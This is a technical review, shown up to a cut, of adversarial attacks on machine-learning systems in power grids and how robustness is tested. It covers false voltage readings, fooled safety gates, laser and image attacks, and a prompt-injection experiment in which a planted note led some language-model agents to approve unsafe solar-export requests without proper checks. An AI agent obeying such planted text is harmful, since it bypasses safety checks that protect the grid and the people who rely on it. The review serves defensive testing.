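*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, by Chung and Zhang, falsifies the readings given to an agent that controls a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the agent sets the solar inverters, batteries, voltage regulators and capacitor banks (which raise the voltage when switched on). Its reward penalises voltages outside the limits, power losses and excessive switching.

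The attacker knows the agent's parameters and can shift any voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal. The attack uses the agent's own estimates of future reward to find the action with the lowest estimate, then changes the readings to make the agent more likely to choose it. Chung and Zhang computed the changes with either the single-step fast gradient sign method or 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

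Each case covers 50 simulated days. The table gives the average daily reward (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, the total number of times a bus voltage deviated from nominal by more than 5%.

| Training | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 (650) | −23.34 (3,000) | −19.96 (5,437) |
| With fast gradient sign attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 (0) | −10.35 (257) |
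| With projected gradient descent | −6.73 | −9.16 (0) | −8.49 (0) |

Against the ordinary agent, the single-step attack reduced the reward more, but projected gradient descent caused almost twice as many voltage violations. The reward combines voltages with losses and switching, so a test that reported only the reward would have ranked the more dangerous attack second. Projected gradient descent also needed smaller changes. It pushed 44% of the altered readings to the limit of the budget, compared with 92% for the single-step attack.

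Adversarial training worked very well in this experiment, and it didn't lower performance on clean data as it usually does for classifiers. The attacks began only after the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, so the agent could first learn to control an undisturbed network. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks also made the agent explore conditions it would otherwise have missed. But the ordinary agent broke the voltage limits 650 times with no attack, so it may have been poorly trained. Compared with a better-trained ordinary agent, the adversarially trained one might show no gain on clean data.

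The zeros in the last row are surprising because a 10% budget is twice the distance from nominal to either limit. The attack can make a voltage 5% above nominal read as 5% below it, and no agent could work out the true voltage from that reading alone. But the observation also included the batteries' charge and the latest settings of the other devices, which the attack left accurate. The trained agent probably learned to rely on these more, so an attacker who falsified them too might undo much of the improvement.

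In other respects, the experiment made the attack unrealistically easy. The false voltages did not have to obey the laws of circuits, so bad data detection might have rejected many of them. A real operator would also investigate if many buses suddenly read 10% low. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to tolerate bad voltage readings, but it does not estimate how often a realistic attack would succeed.

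In some related studies, the attacker changes the devices' settings instead of the readings. Chung and Zhang describe work in which an attacker changes how solar inverters respond to voltage, and an agent adjusts the unaffected inverters to compensate. The agent here is a defence, and its observations may be accurate.

### Perturbation agents

A perturbation agent is test software that alters a control model's observations while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. The simulator keeps the true state, so the tester can check at every step what the control model would have done with accurate data. These tests are becoming more relevant to regulation because Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

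AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, uses perturbation agents in its evaluation. These agents simulate cyberattacks and failures, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's public record on the European Commission's CORDIS site. CORDIS also lists a 2025 paper by Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos that develops the approach for agents that relieve overloaded lines and defines robustness and resilience for those agents.

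Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos use three perturbation agents. One introduces random faults, as failing sensors or communications might. Another estimates a gradient by observing how the control model responds to small changes in its input, so it doesn't need the model's parameters. The third is itself a reinforcement-learning agent that learns when to attack. Comparing the three helps separate ordinary fragility from weaknesses that only a deliberate search would find. Pan and colleagues' random cuts served the same purpose for disturbances.

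Several measurements are useful in such a test. If *G* is the total reward without perturbations and *G*′ the total with them, the relative reward loss is

(*G* − *G*′) / |*G*|.

The share of changed actions is the fraction of steps at which

π(*s*ₜ + δₜ) ≠ π(*s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the true state during the attacked run. Both actions have to come from the same state. If the tester compared the attacked run with a separate clean run, a single wrong action could send the two grids down different paths, and every later difference would count as a success for the attacker.

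An agent can be unsafe even if an attack changes few of its actions, because one wrong action at the evening peak may cause a blackout. Other changes may do no harm, since two switching actions can be almost equally good. The ratio of steps survived under attack to steps survived in the clean run reflects blackouts, but not long periods of poor operation that stop short of one.

Recovery time measures how long the reward takes to return to its normal level once the perturbations stop. Suppose an agent normally earns 10 per step over 100 steps, and an attack lasts from step 41 to step 50. One agent's reward drops to 4 and returns to 10 after step 60. Another agent's reward drops to 8 and stays there until the end. Both lose 120, or 12% of the normal total, but the first recovers ten steps after the attack and the second doesn't recover during the test. Engineers usually use "robustness" to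 describe how small the loss is and "resilience" to describe the ability to recover.

### What AI4REALNET has reported

The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation by its coordinator, Bessa. Its partners include the transmission grid operators RTE, in France, and TenneT, in the Netherlands and Germany.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* lists 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, divided among the three kinds of network. It covers technical performance and the operator's workload, trust and cooperation with the AI system. It also describes plans for two validation campaigns to produce the results. This is a much broader test than a reward score, which makes sense for an assistant whose advice a person can reject.

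CORDIS reports progress up to September 2025, mostly in building tools. The team upgraded its three simulators, connected them to the agents, and developed an agent that learns by imitating good decisions. This agent outperformed reinforcement-learning baselines. The report gives no robustness or recovery scores, so the protocol does not yet show that any of the project's agents resists false data.

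LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy branch, has accepted the project's grid assistant, AINETUS, as an open-source project. It combines several control agents with a display for operators and alarm functions, including one that tries to predict when an agent will fail. Bessa planned to bring the components together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of AINETUS's two use cases includes alerting the operator when limitations in the data prevent full autonomy. That alert would be useful against missing or noisy readings, but false readings that look complete and plausible are harder to detect because they show no sign of poor data.

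### Switching to a fallback controller

An agent could also hand over control when its input looks unfamiliar. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trains several neural networks to predict the agent's future reward and uses their disagreement as a warning. Each network predicts a range of possible rewards with probabilities, and the uncertainty score is

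*U* = average of *d*(*P*ᵢ, *P̄*)²,

where *P*ᵢ is one prediction, *P̄* combines all the predictions, and *d* measures the distance between them. Familiar conditions should produce similar predictions and a low score. If the score passes a threshold, a conventional optimiser chooses the next action instead of the agent.

Zhang tested this on two simulated distribution networks under random noise, unusual demand and weather, and false data. The false-data attacker could change voltages, device readings, line loadings and the power exchanged with the wider grid by at most 0.1 each. In a white-box test, the score generally rose as the attack took more steps. In a black-box test, where the attacker could only query the agent, the score rose at several hours of the day, in a different pattern.

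These results show that the warning responds to false data, but not how much damage the false data did. The attack mainly searched for readings that lowered the networks' predicted reward or raised their predicted cost. Such readings may make the grid look as if it is in trouble without leading the agent to a harmful action. Chung and Zhang's method targets harm more directly because it steers the agent towards an action with a low predicted reward.

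On the larger, 907-bus network, Zhang compared the score with simpler ways of recognising unusual data. When given one normal and one unusual case, the score ranked the unusual one higher 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the number of networks. The best simple method reached 98%, so the score adds little if the only aim is to notice a change.

The score *U* is better at showing whether the change matters. Across unusual cases, its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both rank the cases in the same order. The simple methods had slightly negative correlations. For breaches of the network's limits, the score's correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.11 or less for the simple methods. Zhang gives no separate figures for false data, and an attacker might well make the score unreliable by searching for readings that cause a bad action while keeping *U* low.

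The optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test cases at one threshold and removed 94% of the excess constraint cost in critical conditions. At a less cautious threshold, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88%. These results are useful for heatwaves and solar failures, the kinds of conditions Zhang used to set the thresholds. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because the optimiser also starts from the current state. If the readings of that state are false, the system may correctly recognise that something is wrong but then calculate the cheapest safe action for the wrong grid state.

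A controller designed for use after an attack can have the same problem. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) describes an agent that controls batteries to support a grid after an attack. Its inputs are the voltage, angle and net power at each bus and the charge of each battery. If the attacker still controls some of the meters that supply these values, the agent's response could make matters worse. A fallback for false data needs to use other measurements or choose an action that is acceptable over a wide range of possible states, such as leaving the switches where they are.

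### Which safeguards depend on the same readings

Simulating an action before carrying it out protects well against an agent's own mistakes, but much less against false data if the simulation starts from the same readings. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts and currently carries 95, but an attacker makes it appear to carry 70. The agent proposes a switching action that adds 20. Even a simulator with perfect physics would predict 90, so the action would pass the check, but the load on the real line would rise to 115.

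Some hard limits depend on the readings more than others. A limit built into a device, such as a regulator's highest setting, holds whatever the agent observes. But a permitted setting can still be wrong for the current conditions, as in the example of the eight regulator steps. Zhang's system uses software to keep generators, batteries and other devices within their own ranges, but applies limits on voltages and line loadings as penalties during training. These penalties encourage safe behaviour but can't block an unsafe action when the observation is false.

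Limiting how much an agent can change at once is more helpful. The 118-bus benchmark with the adversarial opponent allows at most three line and three substation actions per step, with no more than one in each area. This limit doesn't need accurate readings, and it gives people and other equipment time to respond. But it can slow a legitimate response to an emergency, and a patient attacker could still cause a series of small mistakes.

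Protection relays, which disconnect overloaded or faulty equipment, usually take their own measurements at the substation. If an attacker has altered only the data on its way to the control centre, a relay still measures the true current, so it is a much more independent check than another calculation in the control centre. The relay doesn't prevent the wrong action, though, and disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its power onto other lines.

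Operator approval also depends on what the operator can see. If the agent, the simulation and the control-room display all use the same false readings, their outputs will be consistent, which may make the operator more confident. An experienced operator might still notice that the proposed action makes no sense for the time of day, or call someone at the substation, but that requires time and a reason for suspicion. People have fewer chances to stop a wrong action when the system acts first and they monitor it afterwards, as with Swissgrid's automatic purchases of control energy.

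Simulation and human approval are still useful because agents make plenty of mistakes even with accurate data. For false data, however, the best addition is probably a second source of measurements for the few quantities that could make an action dangerous, such as the flow on a line close to its limit. The simulation could then use the less favourable of the two readings.

Few experiments test an agent together with its safeguards. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) proposes a common set of tests for power grids, robots, supercomputers and communication networks. The tests combine faults, adversarial perturbations and corrupted telemetry to compare how much risk remains after each system's safety filter. For a grid agent, such a test should send the same false readings to the agent, the simulation and the operator's display, and count how many harmful actions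 still reach the equipment.

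## Attacks through images and text

An attacker usually needs access to a device or network to falsify a meter reading. Pictures and documents are easier to manipulate. Someone who can see a control panel can shine a light on it, and a company that files a maintenance request can write anything in the comments field.

An attacker can change either the image file or the scene in front of the camera. Changing the file requires access to the camera, its storage or its data link, but lets the attacker shift every pixel slightly, as an L∞ budget allows. An attacker without that access can still change the scene, usually by making a large change in a small area, which is closer to an L0 attack. This change has to work despite the camera's angle, the lighting and the distance.

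Text has no natural measure of a small change. Adding "not" to a switching instruction reverses its meaning, while rewriting a whole page can leave its meaning intact. Testers therefore can't report a language model's performance within a perturbation budget ε, so they count how often the model follows planted instructions instead.

### Altered photographs of insulators

Utilities use drones to photograph the insulators that support high-voltage lines. A detection model then draws a box around each insulator and each defect it finds. *Adversarially Robust and Explainable Insulator Defect Detection for Smart Grid Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks that fool such a model by changing the image file, for instance during transmission from the drone to the ground station. The attacker knew the model's parameters. The test set had 85 photographs, 25 of which showed a defect.

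The table gives the mean average precision, a detection score averaged over the two classes (insulators and defects). Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift each value by up to 3% of that range. A budget of 48/255 allows shifts of up to 19%, which a person would usually notice.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
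| None | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, 8/255 | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Fast gradient sign, 48/255 | 88.9% | 93.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 48/255 | 90.8% | 94.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest limit | 92.5% | 95.1% |

These losses are surprisingly small for a model whose input has more than 1.2 million values, and the attack was probably too weak. Projected gradient descent should do at least as much damage as a single step with the same budget, but here it did less. It started from a random point and took 20 steps, each a twentieth of the budget. The steps could move a colour value by at most the budget in total, so a value that started on the wrong side of its original could not reach the opposite limit.

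In *Adversarial training-based robust model for transmission line's insulator defect classification against cyber-attacks*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) found the same unexpected order with another detector. The fast gradient sign method lowered its score of 96.5% by up to 14%, more than the drop of up to 9.9% under projected gradient descent, so this test may also understate the detector's weakness.

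Adversarial training did not appear to reduce performance on clean images, but a test with 85 photographs could easily miss a small drop. The averaged score also doesn't show how many of the 25 defects the model missed under attack, the figure a utility would most want. Larger tests are hard to arrange because utilities often treat their inspection images as proprietary, according to *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026).

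Neither insulator result applies directly to a sticker or a painted pattern on a real insulator. The 2026 study leaves such patterns to future work and notes that they would have to remain effective despite changes in viewing angle, light and image compression.

### A laser pointed at a control panel

*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes an attack that changes the scene in front of a camera. The camera watches the front panel of an industrial device, and a small neural network labels the panel "normal" or "network failure". Some plants use such cameras as an extra check on equipment.

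The tests covered two Siemens industrial controllers, the S7-1500 and the S7-400, and the Omnivise T3000, a Siemens Energy control system for power plants. The S7-1500 shows its status on a small screen, with a green header for normal operation and a red one for a failure. The other two use coloured lights. The attacker pointed a low-power red or green laser at the panel from a motorised mount, without touching the device or its network.

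In one version of the attack, the laser swept across the panel until the model's label changed. In the other, software aimed the laser using a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Each version was meant to make either a healthy device look faulty or a real failure look normal.

Sánchez Collado reports full success for both versions and both aims on all three devices, with the room lights on and off. The results don't include the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated. They also give little support to the dissertation's main argument, that tools for explaining a model's decisions help attackers. The sweep also worked on every device, so the saliency map can at most have saved time.

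In the two situations that Sánchez Collado used to test defences, the laser also fooled a second network with a different design, so the attack depends less on knowing the model. The attacker still needs a line of sight to the panel, and either a view of the camera feed or a way to observe the model's responses. Sánchez Collado suggests that a drone or hidden equipment could provide this, but tested neither.

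Several image filters restored the correct label. Removing green from the picture exposed a failure on the S7-1500 that a green laser had hidden, and removing red cancelled a false alarm on the T3000. Converting the picture to greyscale did not work on the S7-1500, because without colour the model labelled even an unaltered failure screen as normal.

Sánchez Collado tested the colour filters on each device in only one true state and chose the colour to remove accordingly. An operator couldn't choose this way in practice, because they need the camera to find out the true state. Removing green from a healthy S7-1500 would also remove the sign that it is healthy. A filter that dims all very bright spots, whatever their colour, worked in both situations and seems more promising.

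Sánchez Collado also proposes comparing the camera's label with the status the device reports digitally. If the two disagreed, a white curtain would drop in front of the panel, and any coloured spot on it would reveal the laser. The comparison would probably be useful even without the curtain, because the attacker would have to falsify both sources to avoid detection. The dissertation shows that the camera is easy to fool, but it doesn't examine what a control system or an operator would do with the wrong label, so it doesn't show that fooling the camera would affect the grid.

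### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads. It works because the model receives that material and its operator's instructions as text in the same input and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

Some assistants already in use, such as CAISO's Genie and PJM's HyperQ, read text that outsiders may have written. A hidden instruction in a maintenance request might lead Genie to recommend approval and leave out a conflict with another outage. The human reviewing Genie's summary may not notice the omission.

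An agent that can use software tools can encounter planted text in more places, including equipment records, alarm descriptions, manuals and messages from other companies. It could also act on a planted instruction before anyone has read it.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites two earlier tests of language models in energy systems. In 2024, Li, Yang and Sun reported that attackers could inject bad data into the inputs of language models used in smart grids. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because language models have changed so much since. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues used a series of manipulative messages against teams of language-model operators in a simulated nuclear control room. The operators lost critical safety functions despite working in teams.

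### Why agreement can be worthless

Developers often add a checker to a grid agent, either a second language-model agent or a program that simulates each proposed action and blocks unsafe ones. Xia calls such a program a gate.

A second opinion is valuable only if its errors are independent of the first's. Three agents that each make independent mistakes on 5% of requests will all be wrong together about once in 8,000 requests. But they may be wrong together every time if their mistakes come from a falsified reading that all three use. Xia tested one agent with one gate, but the same reasoning applies to any number of agents that share their data.

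The test used a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar installations. The operator had limited the output of some installations, and groups of these sent requests to export more power. Exporting more power raises the local voltage, so a request was unsafe if granting it would raise the true voltage above 1.05 times nominal anywhere on the network. The gate ran state estimation and bad data detection, then simulated the request.

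The attacker knew the operator's model of the grid and could falsify everything the solar installations reported through their cloud service. This access is plausible, since Xia cites a 2025 report of 46 vulnerabilities in inverters and cloud platforms from three major vendors. The falsified reports are hard to detect because few other meters measure the same quantities. In the earlier example of three meters measuring one voltage, two-thirds of a change to one reading appeared in that reading's residual. For the solar power reports in Xia's network, the median share was 1%.

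The gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests used in this test without an attack, but it approved 95% of them when given false data.

### What independent evidence caught

Xia's alternative uses voltage readings that the attacker couldn't alter, from four smart meters near the solar installations. It adds the rise that the simulation predicts to each measured voltage and rejects the request if the total exceeds the limit.

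Suppose the false estimate puts a voltage at 1.026, the meter reads 1.031, and the request would add 0.022. The original gate predicts 1.048 and approves the request. The new check starts from the meter reading, predicts 1.053, and rejects it. Only comparing the meter reading with the estimate would be less effective, because a difference of 0.005 could be an ordinary meter error.

The table shows how each check handled requests close to the limit. "Wrong phase record" means the operator's records list a solar installation under the wrong one of the network's three phases. This error can occur without an attacker.

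| Check | Unsafe approved, false data | Unsafe approved, wrong phase record | Safe rejected, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bad data detection | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| With a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| With a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Asking the solar service again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Comparing four meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Four meter readings plus predicted rise | 3% | 28% | 21% |
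| The same, with a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

How the operator uses independent readings strongly affects how many unsafe requests it approves. Xia tested the state estimator and the direct check with the same four readings, setting both to reject about the same share of safe requests. The estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The estimator reconciles the four meter readings with the false ones, so the meters corrected only about a sixth of the error at the points they measured.

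The trial step applies a quarter or half of the request and checks whether the voltages change as predicted. Used alone, it gave no protection against false data, because the attack barely altered the predicted change. It helped more against wrong records, but the full check, including the trial step, still approved 12% of unsafe requests when a phase record was wrong. The smart meters weren't truly independent in those cases, since the operator interprets their readings with the same faulty records.

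An adaptive attack exposed a more serious weakness in the simulation, which used the installations' own reports to calculate how much more power they could export. By falsifying those reports, the attacker made the predicted rise too small, and the full check approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set. Another attack, designed against the corrected check, still got 20% of unsafe requests approved, but only 1.7% of those that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

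The 22% rejection rate was measured on safe requests that were all within 1% of the limit, and Xia reports that the check almost never rejects safe requests further from it. An operator could use the check only for requests close to the limit. Reading the meters on demand takes minutes, so the method suits decisions about solar exports better than fast control.

### Language-model agents and a planted note

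Xia then gave the decisions to three language models from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each could run the state estimator and the simulation, read smart meters, try part of an action and decide on the request. The prompt didn't tell them to check the meters.

They usually did so anyway. With the agents, none of the 174 unsafe requests under false data ended in a voltage violation, whereas a simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every one. But the agents' caution also meant that in safe cases without an attack, they released only 68% to 76% of the requested power, compared with 96% for the simple program combined with Xia's gate.

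In another set of runs, the data included a note, supposedly from the company managing the solar installations, saying that verification was unnecessary. Each model received 29 unsafe requests. Haiku approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the simulation predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Adding Xia's gate afterwards blocked all three approvals.

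Xia concludes that one sentence stopped two of the three models from checking. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three failures in 87 cases, especially as Sonnet did check some meters. But the low failure rate isn't good evidence of resistance either, because Xia used a single note and didn't adapt it to the models' behaviour. These runs are closer to testing a classifier with one crude perturbation than to searching for its weakest point.

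When Xia offered the gate as a tool in a further experiment, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from errors in the gate itself, mostly due to wrong phase records. The main weakness of a compulsory gate is therefore the evidence it uses, but it still seems sensible where planted text is a realistic threat, because the gate doesn't read that text.

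### Stormbreaker

Small changes to an agent's prompt or tools can alter these results, so a test of one configuration may not apply to another. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built the Stormbreaker testbed partly for this reason. It tests language models and agents in power systems and in the environments that control industrial equipment (US Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, July 2026).

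Stormbreaker offers two methods. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measures the effect. A utility could use it to check whether an agent still resists a planted note after a prompt update. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The limit it finds could partly replace the perturbation budget that text lacks, but it may not hold in other scenarios.

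The testbed extends Mjölnir, which the same partners launched in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model to Mjölnir, run adversarial tests on it and compare its robustness with that of other models.

The department intends Stormbreaker for utilities, grid operators, technology providers and national laboratories, and invites them to request demonstrations. Its announcement contains no test results or mention of prompt injection, so utilities can't yet use it to choose between agents.

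## How robustness is tested by attacking the model

A tester measures a model's robustness by searching for adversarial inputs within a stated budget, as an attacker would, and counting how many succeed. A good score can mean that the model is robust, or only that the tester didn't search very hard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the full NIST taxonomy of attacks, reports that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

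### Access, aim and budget

A test begins with a written description of the attacker. For a disturbance classifier, it might read: "The attacker can alter three of the ten voltage readings, knows the model's design but not its parameters, and wants a line fault to look like routine switching." This description determines most of the later choices, including an L0 budget of three, a surrogate model and a targeted attack.

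*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) limits the attacker to altering the readings. It argues that the model sits in a secure IT system and that the equipment carrying out the model's actions has high security standards, whereas missing and wrong data are common in real grids. The AI4REALNET project uses the paper's perturbation agents.

Sensor accuracy is a sensible lower end for the budget. If voltage sensors are accurate to 0.5%, an attacker who shifts each reading by no more than that (0.55 kilovolts on a 110-kilovolt line) stays within ordinary measurement error. If the developer expresses readings as fractions of the nominal voltage and divides them by a standard deviation of 0.02 before training, a shift of 0.005 becomes 0.25 in the model's units, and the tester has to use that figure in the attack. Physical limits set the upper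 end, because a voltage at which protection would already have disconnected the line would attract attention.

Tjhay and colleagues set their budget at 10% of each reading, citing earlier work for the claim that state estimation can't detect changes up to that size. Tying the budget to a check that control centres run is good practice, but a single percentage is a poor measure of what this check detects. In the example of three meters measuring one voltage, adding 0.1 to one reading (10% of nominal) would almost certainly have set off the alarm. False data of the form *Hc* can be much larger and still pass the check. A better budget for such a model combines a size limit with the residual test.

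### Noise first, then several attacks

Testers first add random noise to the model's inputs, as large as the attack budget allows. This shows how the model handles ordinary errors and provides a baseline for the attacks. An attack that does less damage than noise under the same limits is almost certainly not working properly.

Tjhay and colleagues' experiment shows why the limits have to match. They ran their three perturbation agents against an agent that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid, in 35 runs of up to 28 days each.

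| Perturbation agent | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Total reward and steps survived, compared with clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | 6 to 34, depending on their frequency | Above 90% in most cases |
| Estimated gradient | 1.7 | Above 90% |
| Learned | 53 | Below 30% |

The gradient attack changed fewer actions than random faults did. Tjhay and colleagues treat this as a sign of the control model's resilience, but the attack was quite limited. It only made the model's preferred action look less attractive, without steering it towards a harmful one, and it could change each reading by at most 10%. The random faults could set a reading to zero. The learned agent could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple range check might catch. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the learned agent's success came from good timing and how much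 from being allowed to make larger changes.

After testing with noise, the tester runs several attacks that work in different ways. A reasonable set for a classifier would include projected gradient descent from many random starting points, a smallest-change attack such as Carlini–Wagner, an attack computed on a surrogate model, and at least one attack that uses only queries. Vassilev and colleagues divide query attacks into score-based and decision-based attacks. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores to estimate gradients. Decision-based attacks use only the final label, so they start from an input the model already gets wrong and move along the class boundary towards the original input.

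This variety matters because different attacks fail for different reasons. Among the pretrained forecasters, for instance, TimeMoE looked fairly robust to gradient attacks, but query-based attacks did about twice as much damage.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack takes account of the developer's defences. Vassilev and colleagues summarise three studies that made adaptive attacks a standard requirement of robustness testing. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several defences that hid the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues then described a general method for designing adaptive attacks and used it to bypass 13 published defences.

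A utility can easily hide the gradient by accident. Suppose it rounds each voltage to the nearest 0.01 before the model receives it. A tiny shift in a reading usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the calculated slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. This makes the model look robust, even though rounding can enlarge a small shift. For example, moving a reading from 1.004 to 1.006 changes the rounded value from 1.00 to 1.01, turning a shift of 0.002 into one of 0.01.

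Athalye and colleagues kept the awkward step when computing the model's output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the slope. In this example, the attacker would calculate the slope as if there were no rounding. The result is approximate but usually good enough to guide a search. In tests by Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, a detector of false meter data with a hidden gradient caught no adversarial attacks. Decision trees also have flat slopes, though not by design, so Bahwal and colleagues had to measure the jumps directly to attack them.

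An adaptive attacker facing a random defence, such as the randomly placed zeros in Li and colleagues' detector, would average the gradient over all the arrangements and look for a perturbation that works on most of them.

If the defence includes a detector, the attack has to fool both the model and the detector. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, which is a good reason to doubt a detector that scores far better than any robust classifier. Shi and colleagues' test of their forecast protection did not include such an attack.

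The developer is often a poor choice to run these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, but acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, which makes evaluations less rigorous. A utility buying a model could ask a separate team to attack it, and pay that team for finding failures.

The team should also test the version that will run in the field. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it fits on a small device, such as a smart meter. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can amplify errors and make the model easier to attack, so test results for the full version may not apply to the compressed one.

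### Which measure informs which decision

| Measure | Calculation | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Cases still correct under every attack, divided by all cases | Which of several models to install |
| Attack success rate | Cases an attack flips, divided by cases that were correct before it | Which kind of access to close off first |
| Forecast-error increase | Error under attack minus clean error, divided by clean error | How much reserve to hold, or whether to buy a second weather forecast |
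| Detection rate | Attacks flagged, divided by all attacks | Where to set the alarm threshold |
| Physical impact | Extra load shed, overloaded lines or voltage violations in a simulated grid | Whether the model may act without approval |

Robust accuracy and attack success rate have different denominators. In the 2018 power-quality test, robust accuracy under one attack was 67.5%, or 135 of 200 signals. If the five signals misclassified before the attack stayed wrong, the attack flipped 60 of the 195 that had been classified correctly, a success rate of 31%.

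The person setting the reserve needs to know the size of the forecast error in megawatts and whether the forecast is too high or too low. A percentage increase in the error can sound alarming without helping anyone plan. If the error grows from 1.5% to 12% of demand, it has increased by 700%. At a demand of 8,000 megawatts, that is an increase from 120 megawatts to 960.

A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Physical impact is the hardest of these measures to obtain, because the tester must pass the wrong output through a simulated grid along with the operator's likely response. It is also the closest to what a utility wants to know. (Control agents have further measures, such as recovery time, because their mistakes affect later steps.)

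### An invented example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 970 of 1,000 recorded disturbances when nobody interferes. A tester runs two attacks, each with a budget of 0.5%. The first flips 300 of the 970 correct labels and the second flips 250, with 180 flipped by both. Together they flip 300 + 250 − 180 = 370, so 600 labels stay correct under both attacks.

The measured robust accuracy is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The first attack alone would have given 67%, and the second alone would have given 72%. A case counts as robust only if every attack fails, because an attacker can choose whichever method works on that case.

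True robust accuracy may well be lower than 60%. The tester has an input that proves the failure in each of the 370 flipped cases, but no proof that the 600 survivors would withstand other attacks. A third attack, or more steps of the first, might flip another 50, lowering the figure to 55%. Further attacks cannot raise it, so the measured figure is an upper limit for these 1,000 cases. Random variation in which cases were selected adds roughly three percentage points of uncertainty in either direction.

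The tester then runs the successful adversarial inputs through bad data detection. If both attacks flipped a case, the tester runs both versions, and the case counts as caught only if the detector flags both. The detector catches 250 of the 370 cases. The other 120, or 12.4% of the 970, are wrong labels that would go unnoticed.

This figure applies to attackers who ignore the alarm. Both attacks searched only for a wrong label, so any result that also passed bad data detection did so by chance. An attacker who targets both the model and the check would search each of the 250 cases for a different perturbation that flips the label without changing the residual. If that search succeeded in 90 of them, the unnoticed share would rise to 210 out of 970, or 21.6%. If it succeeded in all 250, the share would be 38.1%, and a stronger attack on the remaining 600 cases could raise it further. Li and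 colleagues' detector of false meter data lost most of its effect against an attacker who targeted both checks.

The 250 caught cases can also do harm. If an alarm makes the control centre discard the readings, an attacker could set off alarms on purpose to leave operators without data during a real disturbance. Vassilev and colleagues class this kind of aim as an availability breakdown, and a tester who is concerned about it should count those 250 cases as harmful.

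### Reporting a range of budgets

A single budget can hide the difference between two models. Suppose the tester compares the classifier above with a second one:

| Budget | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 58% |
| 1% | 8% | 41% |

At 0.5%, the first classifier looks slightly better. If the sensors are accurate only to 1%, the first classifier is nearly useless under attack and the second is safer. A utility that expects attacks to be rare might still prefer the first for its accuracy on clean data. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting such qualities against each other, and note that a method that improves one but worsens another isn't simply an improvement.

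Testing a range of budgets also helps to check the attack. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall close to zero, since the attacker could replace a line fault with a recording of routine switching. If the curve levels off well above zero, the attack's search is probably broken. The small losses in the tests on insulator photographs are suspicious for this reason.

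### Attacks that stop too early

In the insulator tests, projected gradient descent did less damage than a single-step attack, probably because its steps were too small to cover the permitted range. A tester can catch this problem by doubling the number of steps and adding random starts until the success rate stops rising. Reporting how many steps, starts and queries the final attack used also helps.

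A time limit can be legitimate if real attackers must finish before the next readings arrive, as Li and colleagues assumed. But this deadline applies only to an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each set of readings. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, so a test meant to represent a patient attacker should allow preparation time.

### Impossible inputs

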